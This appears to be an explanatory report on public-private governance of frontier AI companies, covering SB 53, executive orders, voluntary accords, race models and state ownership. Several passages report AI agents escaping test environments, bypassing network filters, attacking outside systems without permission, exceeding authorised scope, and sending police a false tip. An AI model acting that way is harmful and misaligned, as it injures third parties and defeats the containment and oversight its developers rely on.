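# Public-private governance of frontier AI companies: market-led, state-led and regulated competition

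## What ties a state and a frontier AI company together?

A frontier AI company trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and DeepSeek in China is close behind them. Most earlier waves of digital technology, up to about the smartphone, rested partly on research that states ran or sponsored, whereas AI developed largely in private firms, with China as a possible exception. This comparison comes from *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. A government that wants a say over the most capable models therefore has to deal with a company that usually understands them better than its officials do. The government can let the company set its own rules, take over or direct the work, or let private companies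 compete under binding rules.

Lawmakers needed a definition they could measure, so they chose computing power. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York amended its own act in March 2026 to match California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a policy institute, which also counts statutes in Illinois and the European Union. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, so a threshold low enough to catch more harmful models also catches harmless ones. The California Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to change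 the definitions.

Contracts and reputation protect a company's paying customers fairly well but do much less for everyone else, which is the standard reason for the state to step in. When an accounting program fails, the harm falls on its buyers, who can switch to another. But when a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's records, the hospital may never have dealt with the company that made the model. California's law addresses harm to bystanders like this. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that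 evades the control of its developer or user. Smaller harms also reach strangers. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions an AI agent (a model that carries out many steps by itself) that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

### The state's seven roles

States also have reasons of their own to be interested, and one government can face the same company in at least seven capacities.

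The state regulates the company. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and China has issued regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI since 2021.

The state is a customer of frontier AI companies, and a large buyer's terms can work much like rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's proposal for a federal law, would have government agencies refuse products that rely on unevaluated frontier models in sensitive settings. A vendor who wanted the contract would then accept evaluation whether or not a statute required it.

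The state can also own part of a company. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in which the US government acquired shares or rights to shares, including 9.9% of the chip maker Intel. TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that President Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

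The state normally pays for the programmes it backs. California would do so for CalCompute, its planned public computing cluster, if the legislature finds the money. In the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, most of the money is coming from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer AMD are together putting in more than $1 billion, against an expected $100 million from the federal budget, according to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). The federal government wants the owners of chips and data centres to carry most of the cost while it cuts its own research budgets. Relying on these companies gives it some reason to keep them content.

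Permits and electricity give the state another form of leverage over AI companies. Large models need data centres, which need land, grid connections and a great deal of power. Trump's Executive Order 14318 of 2025 aimed to speed up federal permits for data centres. Officials who can speed up a permit can usually also delay it, and companies planning to build will take that into account.

The security service is another link between the state and frontier AI companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, decide how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The testing behind that decision is classified. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it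 to other trusted partners.

The state's last role is as competition authority, trying to stop a few firms from closing off a market. In 2025 the US government won judgments against Google over search and advertising technology, and lost a case against Meta. None of these cases was directly about AI models, but CERRE points out that the court, when deciding remedies in the search case, expressly recognised that the outcome could affect AI.

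These roles can conflict. The US military was an Anthropic customer, but the company refused to let it use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and relations broke down, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government generally reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and this was reportedly its first public use against an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts. One judge paused the designation, an appeals court refused a stay in the narrower suit, and the main dispute was still open in July.

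In this case, one department could both stop buying from a company, as any customer may, and warn others that the company was a dangerous supplier, as a security service may. It held both powers during a dispute with the company over contract terms, so outsiders could hardly tell whether the label reflected a security judgement or a buyer's displeasure. Other companies now have to guess whether refusing a contract term will lose them only a sale or lead to much more serious consequences.

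### Four questions, three families

Four questions separate the possible arrangements: who owns the company, who decides on release, who checks the company, and who checks the state.

In a market-led model, private investors own the company, and the company sets its own safety rules and decides when to release. It checks its own compliance or hires someone else to check it. The state relies on voluntary promises and on general laws, such as those against fraud. Courts can review the state's actions, but few of those actions are specific to AI. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits this description. The company judged the model too good at hacking to release to the public and gave access only to selected firms, so that they could repair their defences first. The decision may well have been prudent, but it was Anthropic's to make, and a rival with a similar model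 could have decided differently.

In a state-led model, the state owns, runs or directs frontier development. An official decides whether to release a system, and the inspectors probably answer to the same government as the people running the work. The fourth question is hardest to answer here, because if rules were broken, the state would be breaking its own rules in its own laboratory, and outsiders might never find out.

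In regulated competition, several privately owned companies compete under binding rules that all of them and the state must follow. Each company makes its own release decisions within those rules. A regulator, or an independent auditor working to a stated standard, checks the company's conduct. Courts check whether the regulator acted within the law, a process called judicial review. Complaint channels are a cheaper way to report a breach to a body that must investigate it.

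The legal scholar Anu Bradford, in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, called China's approach to digital technology state-driven and the American one market-driven. CERRE instead uses two scales, one for state control of AI and one for the concentration of private power in a few firms. China scores high on control and low on concentrated private power, since even its large firms serve state goals. The EU combines strong regulation with concentrated private power. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore score lower on control because the most important companies are foreign and beyond their reach. Both scales are useful, but neither measures the limits on the state itself. Two countries could score the same on both even if companies could sue one government and had no recourse against the other.

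No large country fits one family cleanly. China's plans leave much to market forces where officials expect markets to perform better. In the United States, California binds developers by statute, while the federal government asks for what Trump called "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord of September 2026. CERRE reads federal policy since the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a move towards the Chinese approach, with the state and private firms working closely together. It leaves open whether the state or the largest firms have more power.

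Written US policy on model releases also differs from what the government has done. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, disclaims any intention to authorise mandatory licensing of new models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company had to disable both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, but objected that this "should not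 become the long-term default".

In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the Trump administration now chose which organisations got new models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that it gives approvals. These conflicting accounts would be inconclusive on their own, but Lutnick had used the word "approve" in public two weeks earlier.

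### Enforceable rules, capture and credible commitments

A rule is enforceable if someone other than the party it binds can establish a breach, and if a breach has a consequence. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the class, so the rule is enforceable but not a strong deterrent. The September accord meets only part of the definition. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can probably find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the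 deadline breaks no law.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. For example, a testing office would be captured if it softened a damaging report because its director hoped for a job at the company. CERRE expects market concentration to both lower and raise the risk of capture, because a handful of firms is easier to watch than many, but each of them bargains with the state on more equal terms.

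Some critics also fear that the administration will try to please the industry by muting findings from the small federal office that tests AI models, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the office had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think that closeness to the president could bring the office money and attention. None of this proves that the industry has captured the office, which could also lose its independence to politicians without any involvement from the companies. A remedy for one problem, such as closer political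 supervision, may worsen the other.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose something by breaking it. OpenAI proposes a statute that would let developers release a model without penalty if government testers missed their deadline. This would make the promise of a prompt evaluation credible, because testers who delayed would lose their chance to report before the release. Executive Order 14409 is harder to rely on, since its closing provisions create no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and nothing in it prevented the Commerce Department from turning to export controls ten days later. The voluntary testing framework that followed from the order is harder still to rely on, because nobody can hold officials to a text that only the government and perhaps a few companies have read. Officials finalised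 it in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that they had not published it.

### One model, three answers

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer systems faster than almost any human expert. Hospitals and banks would want to use it to find their own weak points, and criminals would want it too.

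Even people who favour binding rules disagree about whether government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI wants the government to evaluate a frontier model before release but "not to approve or block deployments". EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Both proposals count as regulated competition, provided the rules bind the state as well as every company.

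| Arrangement | Who decides on release | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Market-led model | The company, under its own safety policy | Officials can ask it to wait; people whom the model harms can sue afterwards under general law |
| State-led model | The agency that owns or directs the developer | Appeal to a court or legislature, if either has power over that agency |
| Regulated competition | The company, after the evaluation that the law requires; in the stricter version, a regulator can block the release on grounds stated in law | The company can challenge a block in court; outsiders can use a complaint channel if the company or the regulator breaks the rules |

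## What happens when AI companies set their own rules?

A frontier AI company that sets its own rules usually publishes them as a safety framework, a document that links dangerous capabilities to precautions. The company picks the capabilities that worry it most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests new models for them. It promises to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reached "Critical" needed them during development too. OpenAI set the thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were adequate.

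Voluntary commitments are similar promises that a company makes to a government, often alongside its rivals. In a purely market-led model, nobody can fine a company for breaking either sort of promise, although a company that lies about its safeguards may commit fraud. California has moved away from this model by letting its Attorney General sue a company that breaks its own framework. Elsewhere, pressure to keep these promises has to come mostly from customers, courts and insurers.

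Customers can leave a company with a bad reputation if they hear about the problem and care about it. People who are harmed can sue. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful harm) already imposes a duty of reasonable care, and that plaintiffs are bringing claims against AI developers over chatbots' part in self-harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

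Insurance could in principle make carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covers a company's accidents will want to inspect its precautions, and will charge more if they are poor. But the insurer has to know which accidents the company would be liable for. Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments set clear liability standards, so this form of private oversight depends on public law.

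### The case for letting companies decide

Companies know their own models best, and much of that knowledge is proprietary. They can also change a test within weeks, whereas a legislature might need years. A statute that prescribed particular tests in 2023 would probably be badly outdated by now.

Self-regulation also lets companies try different approaches at the same time. If one company's tests miss a dangerous capability, a rival's different tests may find it, whereas a single compulsory test could lead every company to make the same mistake. Wang, Huang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different legal systems (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

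Private rule-making has worked before. American railway companies agreed on time zones, track gauges and signalling through a body called the General Time Convention, and engineers' associations still set many of the internet's technical standards. Hadfield and Freedman accept these successes but think that private bodies reach their limits quickly when they stand alone. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers, so he has a stake in the alternative.)

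A railway with an odd track gauge cut itself off from its neighbours' tracks, so it had good reason to adopt the standard gauge once others did. Safety precautions do not create the same incentive, because an AI company that skips three months of testing may reach customers three months earlier.

### Why two firms both go fast

Take two firms competing for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or fast, and the table gives what each expects to earn.

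| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 72 |
| Firm A is fast | A 72, B 18 | A 40, B 40 |

The total prize is 100 if neither firm goes fast, 90 if one does and 80 if both do, because going fast causes accidents that destroy part of it.

Firm A does not know what Firm B will choose, but it earns 22 more by going fast either way. Going fast raises A's earnings from 50 to 72 if B is careful, and from 18 to 40 if B is fast. B is in the same position, so both go fast and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to be careful does not solve it, since each firm would still gain 22 by breaking the promise.

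Now suppose a fast firm faces a penalty. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If it is above 22, a firm earns more by being careful, whatever the other firm does. With an expected penalty of 25, for example, going fast earns 47 when being careful would earn 50, and 15 when being careful would earn 18. A fine of 100 is too small if inspectors catch one offender in five, but large enough if they catch one in four. If they catch only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 220, more than twice the prize.

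The penalty can come from lost customers, lawsuits or higher insurance premiums rather than the state, if these fall more heavily on careless firms than on careful ones. A small fine changes little. If the prize were about a year's revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be less than a hundredth of the penalty this example requires, even for the smallest company subject to it.

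The result depends on these numbers, which are invented. If going fast against a careful rival earned 45 instead of 72, two careful firms would have no reason to speed up. The dispute over self-regulation is therefore partly about how much time a company gains by cutting corners and how much of an accident's cost it has to bear. Companies that release several models a year also have some reason to stay careful, because they can watch each other and respond to a rival's rushing by rushing too. Such restraint is harder to maintain with six companies than with two, and harder still when much of the risky work happens in secret. An explicit pact to slow down might also break antitrust law.

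### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The two-firm example allows only two levels of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose any level and examines what determines that choice.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

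In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds only one point to a team's score, so when *µ* is large, doing so seldom makes up for a lack of skill.

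The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
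- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. It therefore loses *ε*/*n*.

The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The probability of a disaster is 1 − *s*. With two teams (*n* = 2), full enmity (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

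What the teams know about each other changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners because they cannot win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a long lead can afford to be safe, and a team with a rival close behind cannot. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

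| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Compared with the first row, adding teams raises the risk, while reducing enmity or making skill matter more lowers it. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win.

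In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities is never safer than not knowing them, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The model does not examine what happens when teams can see each other's precautions, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety frameworks.

Some of the model's assumptions make the race look worse than the real one. The modelled race happens once and has one winner, whereas several AI companies sell AI systems at the same time and replace them often. In the model, safety work only slows a team down, although real customers will pay for a system that behaves reliably. The model also has no regulator, court or customer to punish carelessness. At least one assumption makes the race look better than the real one, because every team in the model bears the full harm of a disaster, while a real company would bear only part of the harm it did to strangers.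 The model is therefore useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect, but its percentages are not forecasts.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Merging would also reduce competition, and the model cannot account for any resulting rise in prices or concentration of power.

### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

The best record of voluntary commitments in practice comes from the United States. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to do the following:

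- have people attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, since a thief who copied them could run the model;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can do and where they fail;
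- research risks to society;
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang and colleagues turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every answer and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. So the companies closest to the frontier, whose conduct matters most for catastrophic risk, mostly did better.

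Scores also varied greatly between commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, a good practice that also helps them advertise. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let federal testers examine their models. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is misleading, since half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

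A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some of the companies that scored zero on model weights also hardly develop models. Vague wording could also inflate scores. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

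The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody has a comparison group of similar companies that made no promises. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had reached similar conclusions in *MIT Technology Review* in 2024, based on the companies' own replies. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information.

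Still, the 2023 commitments were flawed regardless of the scores, because the White House created no mechanism for monitoring them. Neither officials nor customers could readily tell which companies kept their word. In the two-firm race, the expected penalty for breaking such a promise would be close to zero.

### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without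 comparable safeguards.

Both changes fit the race model well. In the model, when capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on the size of its lead, and Anthropic's policy now makes a pause depend on much the same thing. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop when the race is close, which is when the model predicts the most danger.

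OpenAI's conduct later in the year is evidence on the other side. In July 2026 its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

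The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Companies therefore do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, even when it delays them and probably costs them money, which a strict reading of the two-firm example would not predict. One likely explanation is that the July attack made going fast riskier for OpenAI, since another accident would have brought lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps legislation. Its leaders may also have been worried about what their models might do. However, the two big pauses both followed accidents. OpenAI alone decided how long they lasted and what counted as enough protection to resume, and no outsider could have enforced them.

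### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments. Its full title, according to Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk*, is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". On the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the title does not limit the accord to future machines far cleverer than people.

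Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (the chip maker Nvidia). Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and a page of signatures. Each company undertakes to do four things:

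1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether those controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
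4. Designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the system, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking are a response to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

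The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a common testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or delay a model that fails an audit.

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies commit to the accord's steps whether or not the law requires them, and "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord could be a trial run for legislation, but it could also delay it. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political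 support for binding rules by giving an appearance of accountability.

On 3 December officials met the companies again and set dates. The White House's list of those present included SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By then the companies are also to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls on their models, according to the White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA reports that each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, a weaker promise than the others.

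The auditors start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so during that time they may have to judge each company against whatever standards it already uses.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord is more precise than its 2023 predecessor because it sets deadlines and names the people who must check the controls. It does less well on fit, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, makes the same promises as OpenAI. Public verification is still the weakest point, because the auditor's reports go to the company's own board.

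## Should the state own or build frontier AI?

A government that does not trust companies to check themselves can seek full or partial ownership of frontier AI development in four ways. In a takeover, the state acquires an existing company and runs it. In a central project, it gathers the most advanced work into one programme. With a minority equity stake, it holds shares in a company that private investors still control. With a public laboratory, it builds its own models while private companies continue to build theirs. States can also direct companies they do not own, using different powers.

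### Taking over existing companies

The Fifth Amendment lets the US government take private property only for a public use and only if it pays "just compensation". Courts interpret public use broadly, so a dispute over an AI company would probably be about the price. Courts normally set the price at fair market value, the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The president also needs authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

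Frontier AI companies would be very expensive for the state to buy. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, 2026), and Anthropic is valued at $965 billion (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). Their combined value is about nine times the $200 billion in research and development that Congress oversees. Regulation costs the state far less, because the government does not normally owe compensation when a rule merely makes a company less valuable.

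The government could buy a company's chips, buildings and model weights, but the staff could resign. Many employees own shares, so fair compensation would make some of them rich enough to leave. The government would need staff to build new models, since a frontier model loses much of its value within months as newer ones appear. If they joined a rival, the government would have paid hundreds of billions of dollars for computers and ageing models.

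In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose a takeover only if the two companies fail financially, which would avoid most of the cost. Congress would oversee the companies' research as it oversees the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities, with regulated fees. Salaries would fall to civil-service levels, and staff who objected could go elsewhere. Fewer might leave after a crash, because private laboratories would have less money to offer.

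Compensation for a failing company can be very low. In 2008 the US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan, and a large shareholder sued. A federal judge found in 2015 that the government had exceeded its powers, but awarded no money because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later dismissed the claim, ruling that only AIG could bring it.

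Schneier and Sanders's condition had not been met by late 2026. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November, and Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that one early investor soon had a paper gain of about $20 billion. President Trump gave a firm no when *TIME* asked him about nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24.

### One central project

The best-developed plan for a central project comes from Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The partners would start with a pilot and gradually invest more as they learned from it. They would then absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Until it absorbed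 those projects, the partnership would be one more laboratory rather than a central project in the full sense.

Belfield combines the partnership with three other institutions. Each country would regulate frontier training at home, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that it did. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, so access to them is the main reward for taking part.

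Belfield thinks a joint project would be more legitimate, safer, less open to misuse and more secure than one run by a technology giant or a single state. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and a company at the third could probably stop organised criminals or a disloyal employee. No AI company met that level in 2024. Keeping out a hostile state is harder still, and companies may need help from intelligence agencies to do it.

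The plan has weaknesses, some of which Belfield acknowledges. He thinks building the four institutions could take decades. He also assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous computing power, concentrated in a few large data centres. If better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many smaller sites, governments would find it harder to see who was training what, and access to chips would be a weaker reward. Belfield accepts that his proposals would then be much less attractive.

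He also argued that few companies could afford the investment needed. He estimated that by 2030, after hundreds of billions of dollars of total investment, a single training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's had. Private investors have since put $122 billion into OpenAI in one funding round, so the shortage of private money looks less serious than it did in 2024.

The partners would also have to agree on who decides how a jointly trained model is used, including whether allies could refuse to let Washington use it in a war they opposed. A right to refuse would check American power in a way that a purely national project would not, but it would also give the United States a reason to keep its best work out of the partnership.

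### Public shares in private companies

A minority stake is the only one of the four forms that the Trump administration has seriously discussed for frontier AI companies, and the usual precedent is Intel. In August 2025 the government acquired about 9.9% of the chip maker's common stock for $8.9 billion. It got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Intel said at the time that the money came from federal grants it had already won but not yet received, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters. Trump told Fortune (2026) that he asked Intel's chief executive to give the country 10% "for free" and that the executive agreed. Intel negotiated the terms while it was waiting for federal money, so they are a poor guide to what a future AI company could expect.

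OpenAI itself raised the idea of a government stake. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first pitched it to the administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company was discussing a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Under the plan, other leading American developers would hand over the same share, and all the stakes would go into a fund similar to Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan might need an act of Congress, and Ziady could not establish whether other companies supported it.

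A month before OpenAI offered shares to the government, the White House had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The government being offered shares was therefore also influencing when the company could sell its product. Outsiders would have found it hard to rule out a trade, even if nobody intended one.

Trump has spoken favourably but vaguely about the government taking stakes in AI companies. On 5 June he described a concept in which "pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). This surprised some of the leading companies (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*), and in July an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about such a stake. When asked in the *TIME* interview about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might.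 Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He appears to have announced no deal with either company since.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public a 50% stake in every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies with large businesses outside AI, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

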